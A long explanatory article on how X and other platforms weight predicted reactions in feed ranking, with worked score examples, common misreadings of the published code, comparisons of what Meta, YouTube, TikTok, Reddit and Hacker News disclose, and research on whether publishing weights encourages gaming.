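If X announced that it had doubled the ranking weight on reposts, anyone could check the claim against the published code, but they would learn very little about which posts people were now seeing. The example below uses four of X's August 2026 weights, with invented probabilities for one reader and two posts.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance for post A | Chance for post B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
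|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | −0.0234 |
| Score | | | | 0.0866 | 0.0716 |

Post A ranks above post B. If X doubles the repost weight to 2, A's score rises by 12% to 0.0966 and B's rises by 49% to 0.1066, so B moves ahead.

The size of the increase is a poor guide to its effect on these two posts. They change places when the repost weight passes 1.6, so raising it to 1.5 would not have changed their order, and raising it from 2 to 10 would not change it again. The effect also depends on the reader. For someone half as likely to repost either post but otherwise the same, the doubled weight gives A a score of 0.0866 and B a score of 0.0716, so A stays ahead.

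X could also get the same order by keeping the repost weight fixed and halving all the others, including the negative ones. The ratios would be the same as if it had doubled the repost weight, and the company could truthfully say that it had left reposts alone. Something similar has happened with direct messages. From August to December 2026, X kept the weight on sharing a post by direct message at 5 but raised the weight on likes, so the weight on a predicted share fell from ten times that on a predicted like to about seven times.

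### One report and 468 likes

When X published its August weights, people divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk's thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, posted on the day of the release, warned that "One report can destroy your entire post."

The division is correct, but the weights multiply the predicted chances that one reader will report or like the post, not counts of past reports and likes. If the predicted chance of that reader reporting post A doubled to 0.02%, A's score would fall by another 0.0234, the same loss as if the predicted chance of a like had fallen from 10% to about 5.3%. The post's score for other readers would depend on the predictions for those readers.

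The comment that X added to its code on August 14 was a response to the 468 claim, according to Antipov. X also explained there why mass reporting is not a simple way to suppress someone's posts. A negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, and the ranking system counts it only if that person came across the post in the main feed. If members of a group chat open a post from a link and all report it, their reports should not have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence model training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

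Even writers who know that the weights apply to predictions can easily describe them as if they applied to counts. *X published the real rules of reach* explains that the system works with predictions rather than counts, then tells readers that one report "outweighs a big pile of likes." Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, repeats a Business Insider reading of the code in which replies and quotes earn about 5 points "per action." The accurate wording would be "per unit of predicted probability for a given reader," which is much longer.

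### Weights also depend on how common an action is

A large weight does not necessarily mean that the platform values an action highly. The weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to another comment in X's code, summarised in *X published the real rules of reach*. Copying a link has a weight of 20, which is 40 times the weight of a like. But if a reader is 100 times less likely to copy a post's link than to like the post, the link term adds only 40% as much to the score as the like term.

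An outsider who sees only the weight can't separate these two influences. Suppose X moved the repost button into a menu and people reposted half as often. Once the model had learned this, its repost predictions for posts A and B would fall to 0.005 and 0.0175. Doubling the repost weight would then restore both original scores. X would have doubled the weight to keep the feed the same, but anyone who heard only about the doubling would expect the feed to show a larger share of widely reposted posts.

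Retraining a prediction model can change posts' scores without changing any weights. If a new model predicted twice the chance of a repost for every post, the scores would be the same as if X had doubled the repost weight, but the published list of weights would not change.

Headlines can blur this difference. In its headline about X's planned prediction models, IBTimes UK claimed that Musk had changed the algorithm "to focus on read time", which sounds like a new set of priorities.

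### Other settings can cancel a change

X's later adjustments can cancel the effect of a weight change on ranking. If post B comes from an account that the reader doesn't follow, the 0.75 multiplier lowers its score to about 0.080 even with the doubled repost weight, so it still ranks below A, which scores 0.0966. The repost weight would have to roughly triple for B to rank first. If B comes from a followed account but is its author's second post in the batch, it keeps 62.5% of its score and still ranks below A, at about 0.067.

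Other rules can reorder the posts even when no weight changes. If post A had the reply-bait label that Mick describes and lost its credit for predicted replies, its score would fall to 0.0366, well below B's, even at the old repost weight. The published August code also contains a complete but disabled alternative scoring mode that scores each post relative to the average of its batch. Turning it on could change many feeds without changing the weights table.

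There may also be no single feed to compare before and after. Platforms run many experiments at once, and a reader can be in several. If a company is testing two versions of each of ten settings and assigns people to each test separately, there are 1,024 possible combinations. "We doubled the repost weight" could be true for 1% of readers, or for everyone except a group kept on the old weight for comparison. The effect could also depend on which other tests a reader is in, because a higher repost weight does less to promote widely reposted posts if another test is already reducing their scores.

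### A higher score and a larger audience

Twitter's 2023 multiplier for paying subscribers led to a similar misunderstanding. Messing noted that it quadrupled the scores of subscribers' posts for their followers and doubled them for everyone else. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute article on the release, called it "completely incorrect" to read this as two to four times the reach.

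A simplified example shows how score and reach can come apart. Suppose each reader sees a post only if its score passes a cut-off, and three subscribers each have 1,000 followers:

- The first author's posts already pass the cut-off for 900 followers. No multiplier can raise that author's reach among followers by more than 11%.
- The second author's posts pass for 50 followers and fall a little short for another 300. Quadrupling the scores takes the audience from 50 to at least 350, a sevenfold gain.
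- The third author's posts score less than a quarter of the cut-off for everyone. Quadrupling the scores changes nothing.

Space in a feed is also limited, so some of the exposure each subscriber gains is lost by other authors. If every account a reader followed had paid, the multiplier would not have changed how those accounts ranked against each other.

In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, a 2023 reading of the code, Pashanomics expected the multiplier to help popular accounts most. Twitter applied it near the end of the process, to posts that had already passed an earlier selection, and posts by popular accounts passed more often. In the example above, though, the author with the largest audience had the least room to grow. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the code which was larger. Narayanan thought only Twitter could know, and only if it had run an A/B test.

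### Readers and authors respond

These examples assume that everyone's behaviour stays the same, but people react to a changed feed, so the effect of one adjustment to a weight can keep changing over time. If X doubled the repost weight, readers would see more posts that they were likely to repost. They would probably repost more, and their followers would see some of those posts in turn. Records of this activity would then help train the next model, which might predict more reposts than the old one and push such posts higher again.

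Pashanomics describes how this complicates training. A model trained on the third day learns from what people did on the first two, but an earlier ranking system chose what those people saw. Posts that system ranked low got few reactions, partly because few people saw them.

Some authors would also respond by asking for reposts, much as publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's point scale in 2018, and X might then introduce a new label or penalty. By that point, a measurement taken in the first week would be out of date.

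Some effects can outlast the setting that produced them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Their views did not shift back once the ranking was off, according to a blog commentary also titled *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. This is partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow more conservative influencers, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Similarly, if X doubled the repost weight for two months and then restored the old value, users might not get their old feeds back, because they would have followed new accounts in the meantime.

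### How people misread the published code

Within days of Twitter's March 2023 release, people made several confident but mistaken claims about it. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post that collected early reactions, includes one of the most influential. According to this claim, a like gave a boost of 30, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1, so likes and retweets were far more valuable than replies.

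Messing traced numbers like these to code for search and for fetching candidate posts. The main ranker, which produced the final scores, gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, which is 810 times the one-thirtieth of a like implied by the earlier list.

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a different explanation. It reports that Twitter's engineers called the earlier weights a leftover from former chief executive Jack Dorsey's time and replaced them on GitHub. The timing suggests this explanation is incomplete. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, posted the main ranker's formula on March 31, the day of the release, and pointed out that replies were its most important signal, so both sets of numbers were public from the start.

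Both could also have been in use at different stages. Pashanomics found that the "light" ranker, which made an early selection, favoured likes and retweets, while the "heavy" ranker favoured replies. A post needed to do well at each stage, so a reply had no single value in likes, even within one company's feed on one day.

Landian News also mistakenly took the lack of a weight for verified users in the main list as a sign that Twitter might soon recommend only verified users' posts. The list contained weights for predicted actions. The multiplier for paying subscribers was elsewhere, in the code that assembled the feed.

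Other readers assumed that any label in the code affected ranking. Some claimed that Twitter was lowering the rank of tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the relevant code applied to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Labels such as "author_is_elon" also drew attention. According to Messing, Twitter used them to measure how changes affected Musk and prominent Democratic and Republican accounts, and it sent the results to its testing system. These measurements did not directly boost any account, but they could still influence the feed without appearing in the scoring formula if staff would not launch a change that reduced Musk's reach.

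Even Messing's careful account contains a figure that does not match the published weights. Messing equates a reply with 27 retweets, but the published weight of 13.5 makes a reply worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes. Messing may have mixed up the units or used an earlier version of the weights file.

### Old numbers in new guides

The 2023 weights were then reported as current even after X had replaced the system that used them. On January 20, 2026, when X released its new Grok-based code, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that "research into the code" showed a weight of 13.5 for replies, 0.5 for likes and 75 for a reply that the author answers. Those were the 2023 values, and X had still not disclosed the new ones, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* pointed out when it called the supposed 75-fold boost for replies a rumour.

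The rumour persisted. In April The Keyword, a marketing news site, presented this list as an analysis of the new code by a growth researcher named Charles Floate:

| Action | Value in The Keyword's list | 2023 main ranker, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Repost | 20 | 2 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 150 |

The list appears to combine two old sources. Its values for replies and answered replies match the 2023 main ranker, but it values a like at 1 instead of 0.5, so each kind of reply is worth half as many likes as in that ranker. Its repost value of 20 matches the number people had taken from the search code in 2023. The article also says that a two-way conversation is worth about 150 likes, which makes sense only if a like is worth 0.5.

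The Keyword concluded that brands should answer people who reply to them. This may be good advice for other reasons, but nobody outside X could have derived it from the January code.

Commentators were no more cautious when the numbers were missing. X's May release left out the file of weights, but Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* said it was beyond debate that the code "reveals exactly how the platform distributes content."

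The August numbers are also out of date. The calculation behind the 468 claim would give about 331 with the December weight on likes. *X published the real rules of reach* had anticipated this and advised readers to trust the source file rather than a screenshot, "including this one."

### Describing a change by its results

A platform can still explain what a weight change did by reporting measured results. The public heard X's boost for mutual follows described as "a small tweak", as Moon reported. A fourfold rise in the reply weight sounds dramatic, but it does not quadruple a qualifying post's score. If post A in the earlier example came from a mutual, its score would rise from 0.0866 to 0.2366, or about 2.7 times. The reported results, more original posts and slightly less time on the platform, are the most useful to outsiders, who can understand them without knowing the formula or any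 predicted probabilities. For a doubled repost weight, X could similarly report how many posts on a typical first screen had changed, and what happened to reposts, reports and views of small accounts' posts.

Researchers can also measure a feed's effects without knowing its weights. Gauthier and colleagues found that participants who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't identify which ranking weight was responsible, but for many public questions the overall effect matters more than which weight caused it.

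Even a measured effect has to be stated relative to a baseline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The myth of the algorithm* explains that researchers use "algorithmic amplification" to mean the extra reach a ranking system gives some content compared with a neutral alternative. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, whereas a test of a doubled repost weight would compare the new ranking with the previous one. The same posts could gain reach by one comparison and lose it by the other.

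Results also need a date, because weights change. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that after researchers linked X's ranking to rage bait, Bier, who had by then left the company, confirmed that X had once favoured replies but wrote, "This is no longer true." In the August 2026 weights, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a predicted like, down from 27 times in 2023. Someone could say that X still favours replies because they count more than likes, or that it has stopped favouring them because their weight relative to likes has fallen since 2023.

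## What have other platforms disclosed?

X is the only large platform whose current ranking weights anyone can look up. Other companies mostly publish signals, their name for the inputs to a prediction model, such as how often a reader has liked an author's posts. To work out why one post ranked above another, an outsider would also need the formula that combines the predictions, the weight given to each one, and any changes the company has made since publishing the signals.

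| Service | Signals | Order of importance | Formula | Ranking weights | Dated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Categories and examples | Three broad groups | No | Old values, from leaks | Revision date only |
| Instagram | Examples | No | Outline, in a research paper | No | Revision date only |
| Threads | Examples | No | No | No | Revision date only |
| YouTube | Main types | No | One version, in a research paper | No | No |
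| LinkedIn | Some, in research papers | No | Outline, in research papers | No | No |
| TikTok | Main types | A few hints | Simplified, from a leak | No | No |
| Hacker News | Main inputs | Follows from the formula | Basic version | Yes | No |
| Reddit, until 2017 | Main inputs | Follows from the formula | Yes | Yes | In the code's history |

### Meta's system cards

In June 2023 Meta released 22 system cards, web pages that each describe one AI system in its products. Meta's index now links to 30, including one for the system that suggests matches on Facebook Dating.

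Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* card, revised June 24, 2026, covers how Facebook's main feed ranks posts from friends, Pages and groups that the user has chosen to connect with. The system follows the usual steps of fetching posts, making predictions and sorting by score. A lightweight model narrows the posts to about 500 before the main scoring, and the system tries to avoid showing several posts of the same type, such as videos, in a row.

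Meta lists ten predictions on the card, with four or five signals for each. Four of the ten concern skipping or scrolling past something. Others include the chance that a reader will open a post in full screen, look at the list of people who liked it, or follow a link out of Facebook. One signal for predicting whether someone will scroll past a post is how often that person has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days.

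None of the ten predictions Meta lists is simply the chance that the reader will like, comment on or share the post. Two vaguer ones, about a "strong intent" to engage with a connection, may include those actions. Meta calls the ten "some of the significant predictions" and doesn't explain how it chose them.

Meta also doesn't explain in the card how Facebook turns the predictions into a score. A high predicted chance that a user will scroll past a post presumably lowers its position, but Meta doesn't confirm this or give the size of the effect. It calls the mix of these posts and recommended ones, which have a separate card, "a balanced combination", but doesn't explain how Facebook combines them. The revision date shows that someone edited the page in June, but not what they changed or whether the feed changed too.

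### A longer list, in three groups

Meta published a fuller list alongside the first cards. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta announced that it would also show how often the feed tends to use each prediction. The page has 36 entries covering more than 100 prediction models, because Meta merged similar ones. Meta sorted the entries into three groups by how well they indicate that a reader will value a post, and listed them alphabetically within each group.

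Meta says its feed uses the top group of predictions most often. This group includes the chances that a reader will share a post, click on it or spend time viewing it. The second group includes the chances of a like, a comment and a "worth your time" survey answer, and the third includes the chance of a report. An outsider can't convert these groups into weights, because a prediction that rarely matters can still have a very large weight, as reports do on X. Meta adds that the impact of each prediction varies by person, since time spent reading is a better guide than likes for someone who never uses the like button.

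Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero in 2020, but according to the list, it now uses predicted angry reactions to push posts down. Meta doesn't give the date of that change or the size of the penalty.

The top group also includes the number of extra comments a post is likely to get if the reader comments on it or shares it. This resembles the downstream term that Facebook's staff wanted to remove in 2020. The company apparently still predicted these chains of reactions when it wrote the list, but the list doesn't give the prediction's weight, so outsiders can't tell how much it affects the ranking.

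### Instagram and Threads

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, revised on June 29, 2026, also lists predictions, ten in this case, without their weights. Three of them are about the first post in the feed: whether the reader will skip it, whether they will spend more than ten seconds on it and whether it will keep them in the feed for the rest of the session. These three fit the account by Meta's researchers, described earlier, of a separate formula for the top of a session, but the card does not mention that there are two formulas.

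Parts of the card are hard to interpret. Instagram first selects about 700 posts and then scores about 500, and Meta doesn't explain what happens to the other 200. One listed signal for whether a reader will turn on a video's sound is "whether you turn the sound on while watching", which can't be recorded until the video is shown. Meta may mean the reader's past habits, or it may have listed the outcome the model is trained to predict as if it were an input.

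The card for Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X, is older and more technical. *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* dates from March 2025 and calls the app "Text Post App", apparently an internal name. The signals it lists for predicting the next like include up to 100 posts that the reader has liked in the past 15 minutes, which suggests that the feed can react within a single session. The description of another signal uses the term "vpvd impressions" without explaining it.

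On December 7, 2026, Meta gave a plainer account in a guide for people who want a larger audience on Threads. According to *Meta Finally Explains How Threads Decides Who Sees Your Posts* (Qureshi, 2026), the system predicts positive reactions, such as likes, replies, saves, shares and follows, and negative ones, such as scrolling past a post, hiding it or muting its author. The ten predictions on the 2025 card don't include saves, follows, hides or mutes. Threads may have added them since, or Meta may have left them off the card, and a change log would show which. In the guide, Meta names three groups of factors (the reader's past engagement, the reader's history with the author, and details of the post) and stresses that no single one controls reach. Qureshi's account of the guide doesn't include any weights.

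### YouTube and LinkedIn

YouTube and LinkedIn have explained more to other engineers than to their users. YouTube's help pages name the main influences on recommendations, such as a person's viewing history, searches, subscriptions and likes. Its researchers' papers, discussed earlier, give much more detail, including a ranking formula.

Narayanan's 2023 guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute summarised YouTube's main goal as expected watch time. A video that a person ignores counts as zero minutes, and one they abandon after a minute counts as one. The 2024 paper by Google researchers instead puts satisfaction at the centre of the formula. Both descriptions could be right for their dates or for different parts of YouTube, but the company has no public record of changes that would show when one goal replaced the other.

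LinkedIn's engineers have described their model and tuning method in papers, but members can't look up how much a comment currently counts relative to a like. Research papers rarely include actual weights, and Pinterest's single published ratio is an exception. Teams publish papers when they have a new method to report, so a company can change its feed many times between papers.

### TikTok's formula and its Chinese twin

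TikTok has published general explanations of its recommender since 2020. That year the company said neither an account's follower count nor its past record directly affected whether the system recommended its videos, according to Tech Brew (2020). Follower count can still have an indirect effect, because an account with many followers will collect views, and those viewers' reactions can feed into later predictions.

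The formula itself came from a leak. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith obtained "TikTok Algo 101", a document that engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical employees. A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of the Times report, gives the formula as:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

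The Times did not define the terms, but each P is probably the predicted probability of an action, E the expected viewing time, and each V the value TikTok places on that action. That would make V a ranking weight and the formula the usual weighted sum. The document contained no values for V, and Gizmodo Australia quotes a passage from it that calls the equation "highly simplified".

The missing values can determine which of two videos ranks first. Suppose a viewer would probably watch video A for 20 seconds and has a 5% chance of liking it. For video B the figures are 10 seconds and 10%, and the other predictions are equal. Video A ranks first if TikTok values a like at less than 200 seconds of viewing, and B ranks first if it values a like at more. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because TikTok hasn't disclosed that value. On X in August 2026, a like was worth 125 seconds, so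 A would have ranked first.

Even so, the leak revealed choices that a list of signals would not. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists the algorithm's goals as "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value" and "platform value", and the leaked document describes adding daily active users as the ultimate goal. The document also describes possible adjustments to the score: TikTok might lower the score of videos in a category the person had already watched that day, to prevent boredom, and it penalised videos that explicitly asked for likes.

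Much of this was already public in Chinese. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* quotes the news site Protocol, which found the same formula, word for word, in a guide that had circulated on Chinese platforms since January 2021. The guide didn't name the app it described, but Protocol concluded from several clues that it was Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. One clue was that the guide's list of the app's main competitors didn't include Douyin.

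In 2025, during a Chinese regulatory campaign on algorithms, Douyin published an explanation of how it combines predicted actions with value weights, the same basic structure as in the leaked document. The explanation confirms that the company chooses how much each action is worth, but leaves open the more contentious question of what those choices are.

TikTok also runs transparency centres, where invited visitors can see how it recommends and moderates videos. The joint venture that took over TikTok's US operations in January 2026 announced that it would retrain, test and update the recommender on US users' data and run it in the US cloud of Oracle, one of its investors. Oracle also became responsible for auditing the venture's security commitments. Retraining changes the P terms in the formula but not the V terms, and an auditor's access doesn't make either public.

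### Formulas that outsiders could calculate

Older discussion sites used formulas simple enough for a reader to check. Reddit kept most of its code public until 2017. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, its "hot" ranking was:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t ÷ 45,000

Here *t* is the number of seconds between a fixed date in 2005 and when the post was submitted. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 net votes to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each step adds one point, the same boost a post gets from being submitted 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. A post with 1,000 net votes therefore ties with one that has 100 and is 12.5 hours newer.

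Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has used this basic formula:

score = (points − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A one-hour-old story with 21 points scores about 2.8 and ranks above a six-hour-old story with 101 points, which scores about 2.4. The exponent of 1.8 acts as a ranking weight, since a larger one would make stories sink faster.

These formulas use votes already cast and apply the same way to every reader. A story's points and age are public, so a reader can calculate the expected order and notice when the actual order differs, which isn't possible on X.

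But neither site published everything. Reddit withheld its code for countering spam and vote manipulation. Hacker News says in its public FAQ that user flags, anti-abuse software, a penalty for overheated discussions and moderators' decisions affect rank, but it doesn't give details. If a story falls faster than the formula predicts, one of these is probably the cause, though readers can't tell which. Reddit's home feed has since moved to personalised ranking, so the old formula no longer explains what most of its users see first.

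### Choosing a feed or a topic

Bluesky, another rival to X, lets people choose among feeds, including ones written by outside developers. When someone opens a custom feed, the developer's server sends Bluesky an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app loads and displays those posts. A custom feed might list every post that contains a certain word, newest first, or it might use a prediction model as opaque as any large platform's. Bluesky doesn't require developers to publish their rules, but a reader who dislikes a feed can switch to another without leaving the network.

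Meta has instead kept its feed formula private and given people ways to adjust the results. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists topics the system predicts a person likes and lets them add or remove some. Instagram began testing it for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. Social Media Today reports that Instagram extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Later that month, Instagram began testing shortcuts to the controls, according to *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (Mangalam, 2026).

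The list shows people what Instagram has inferred about them and lets them correct it. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the recommendations changed surprisingly quickly, although the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. People can't use the feature to ask for fewer advertisements or, as Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, for more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram therefore gives users some influence over topics but still controls the balance between posts from friends, strangers and advertisers.

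Threads lets people request changes to their feeds in words. With "Dear Algo", which Meta launched in February 2026, a person writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts". PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that each request lasts 72 hours and that the feature began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Others can repost a request to try it on their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In June Meta added "Your Algo", a personal setting based on the same idea, according to its *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*.

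A person who asks for more podcasts knows how long the request lasts but not how far it moves podcast posts up the feed. Meta says Facebook's "Show more" button "temporarily" raises the ranking score of a post and others like it, but doesn't say for how long or by how much.

As part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general, teenagers in the United States will be able to choose an Instagram feed in December 2026 that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise an account will be able to make this feed the default, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Users can check the effect of this setting, unlike that of a topic preference, because each post should be older than the one above it.

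## Why do platforms keep the parameters private?

Companies usually defend secret algorithms by arguing that people would game the system, that competitors would copy it, or that machine learning has made it too complex for anyone to explain. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that the first two concerns are sometimes genuine, but warn that these arguments can also hide choices that serve the company rather than the public. Platforms can also argue that trained models may reveal private information about users and that published documents take work to keep current.

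Complexity is a poor reason to hide ranking weights. Anyone can understand that a reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, even though nobody fully understands a network with millions of learned parameters. The other reasons are all valid for some part of a ranking system, though not always for the weights.

### Would authors game the feed?

When a platform publishes its weights, authors can see which reactions are most worth seeking. Under X's August 2026 weights, raising a reader's predicted chance of copying a post's link by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.02 to the post's score, as much as raising the predicted chance of a like by four percentage points. An author who knows this may ask readers to copy the link. If enough authors do so, a copied link is no longer a sign that someone found the post worth sharing, and the feed fills with requests to copy links.

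Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, modelled this loss as a game between an algorithm's designer and the people who supply its data. The designer commits to a rule, and the users respond. The loss is a ratio:

price of transparency = designer's cost with a public rule ÷ designer's cost with a hidden rule

If the designer's loss from mistakes is 100 under a hidden rule and 130 under a public one, the price of transparency is 1.3. In the model, people can act strategically only when the rule is public, so secrecy prevents gaming completely. This assumption strengthens the case for secrecy, but it doesn't hold for feeds.

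People who post can see which posts spread and make more like them. Facebook kept its 2018 point scale private, yet publishers and political parties soon noticed that harsher posts did better. YouTube doesn't publish its current weights either, but *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) notes that a web search for "YouTube algorithm" brings up thousands of results from marketing firms and others advising creators on how to manipulate it.

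Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, therefore studied people who try to learn a hidden rule and then game what they think it is. They compared two rules that both allow for gaming, one hidden and one public:

price of opacity = error with the hidden rule − error with the public rule

They found conditions under which the decision-maker makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret. For example, a hypothetical platform might promote posts of at least 300 words, expecting good authors to write a little more to qualify. If the threshold is secret, some good authors will stop at 250 words and miss out, while worse authors who guess correctly will pad their posts to 300.

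Hiding the current rules can also leave people responding to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules. The guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes can then grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ reflects how much weight older rules keep. At γ = 0.9, the factor is ten. This is a worst case rather than a forecast. The model's assumption about people's behavior resembles what happened on X in early 2026, when guides recommended tactics based on weights from 2023.

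### When disclosure helps the platform

In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a broad set of conditions under which a company gains by revealing its algorithm. In their model, a firm wants to hire productive people and can look at two kinds of feature: those that are hard to acquire and raise productivity, such as skills, and those that are easy to acquire and only correlate with it.

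While the algorithm is secret, the feature that is easy to acquire is useful because applicants don't know that it counts. Once the firm reveals the algorithm, everyone acquires that feature, and it no longer separates good applicants from bad ones. Able applicants then have to stand out by acquiring the feature that is harder to acquire, which is more informative to the firm and also makes them better at the job.

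Whether this works depends on how much effort applicants must make. Suppose a job is worth 4 to an applicant, and a training course takes time and effort equivalent to 2 for an able applicant and 6 for anyone else. Only able applicants will take the course, so the firm can tell the groups apart. If the course takes able applicants 5, nobody will take it. Disclosure then destroys the low-effort signal without creating a better one, and the firm would have done better to keep quiet.

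Applicants can lose even when the firm gains. An able applicant who would have got the job anyway now has to spend 2 on the course. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar conflict on a platform that recommends products, where making the recommendation rule public benefits the platform but can harm its customers, including those who search for alternatives.

Carnegie Mellon University quotes Huang as saying that the hiring results apply to other situations in which a firm wants to learn private information about people. A feed fits this description only in part. Authors know things the platform doesn't, such as whether they checked a claim before posting it. But a feed scores posts by readers' predicted reactions, so an author who knows the weights must still influence those readers or recruit accomplices to benefit.

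Cofone and Strandburg give four conditions that must all hold before disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming. They wrote about decisions such as loans and hiring, but the conditions also distinguish between tactics on a feed:

| Condition | Asking readers to copy a link | Writing an explanation that people finish |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is an imperfect measure of what the platform wants | Yes | Yes |
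| The author can change it | Yes | Yes |
| The change is worth its cost to the author | Usually, since it takes one sentence | Sometimes |
| The change doesn't make the post any better | Yes | No |

Publishing the weight on viewing time could do less harm than publishing the weight on copied links, although authors can also inflate viewing time by stretching out a weak post. Disclosing a platform's overall goal or the type of model it uses should carry little risk, because authors can't change either.

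### What happened after X published its weights

On August 13, 2026, the day of the release, Malk published five rules for authors on using the new weights. The first was "Make content people want to copy the link from." Four days later, Hutchinson relayed Business Insider's finding that a copied link was worth 40 likes.

*X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026), a guide for musicians and marketers published on August 28, recommends ending promotional posts with a question, such as which mix to release first. It also recommends getting fans and mailing-list subscribers to comment within 15 minutes of posting.

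Some of these tips are more harmful than others. If authors follow Malk's rule by writing posts that people want to pass on, X gets what it presumably wanted. Organising fans to comment is closer to gaming the ranking, because the comments reflect the author's request as well as the fans' interest in the post.

Houghton's guide also shows that publishing the weights doesn't guarantee accurate advice. It warns musicians that links to sites such as Spotify trigger penalties, but the August weights give a small positive value to opening a link. Guides don't depend on published weights, either. When X released code without its weights in January, PiunikaWeb wrote that people "wasted no time tearing it apart" for clues about reach.

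X later added defences against several of these tactics. In addition to the November labels for posts that fish for reactions, by early December its code named a "copy link bait" check for posts that ask readers to copy the link. If the labels are live, a post marked for pushing shares gets no credit for predicted shares, including copied links and direct messages. If a reader has a 0.3% chance of copying the link and a 1% chance of sending the post in a direct message, the labelled post would lose 0.11 points.

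X released the weights, people published guides to using them, and X then had to write new checks. This fits the argument that publishing the weights encouraged gaming, but X was fighting engagement bait before the release. Hutchinson (2026) reported on July 16, in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, that X would remove people from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement three or more times. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, gave the example "I'll follow everyone who replies" and said X would also consider suspending such accounts.

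X was paying authors for popular posts, so they had a reason to beg for replies even when the weights were private. Bier also said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest cycle. People can copy a viral post without knowing any of the ranking weights.

The copy-link check is better evidence than the reply label that publication had an effect. Before August, outsiders had no current figure for how much more a copied link counted than a like. Still, the check doesn't show how often people asked for copied links, and X may have written it as a precaution. X also left the weight on copied links at 20, though it could have cut that weight quickly if requests had made copied links useless as a signal. It may have seen little abuse or decided that the check was enough.

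X could answer the question more directly from its own records. It could count the posts in which users asked readers to copy the post's link, before and after August 13, and compare the change with the change in requests for bookmarks, which have a weight of zero. If requests for copied links rose much faster in the weeks after that date, the published weights would be the most likely explanation.

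### Can a platform publish and still catch cheats?

Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute article on Twitter's 2023 release that gaming is not, in principle, an argument against transparency, because platforms can detect it and design their algorithms to resist it. Narayanan added that this would be "easier said than done" at Twitter, which had let many of its engineers go.

X's reply-bait label shows how detection could discourage begging for replies even when the weight is public. At the August weight of 5, a post with a 1% chance of a reply gets 0.05 points. If begging raises the chance to 2%, the post gets 0.10 points, but if X catches it, the post gets nothing for replies and loses even the 0.05 it would have had without begging. Begging therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. If begging raises the chance of a reply to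 4%, it raises the expected score unless X catches at least 75% of such posts.

Labeling posts as bait can also hurt honest authors. A sincere question may look much like reply bait, and a mistaken label would remove the 0.05 points that the post had earned fairly. A platform has to weigh these mistakes against the bait it would miss if it labeled fewer posts.

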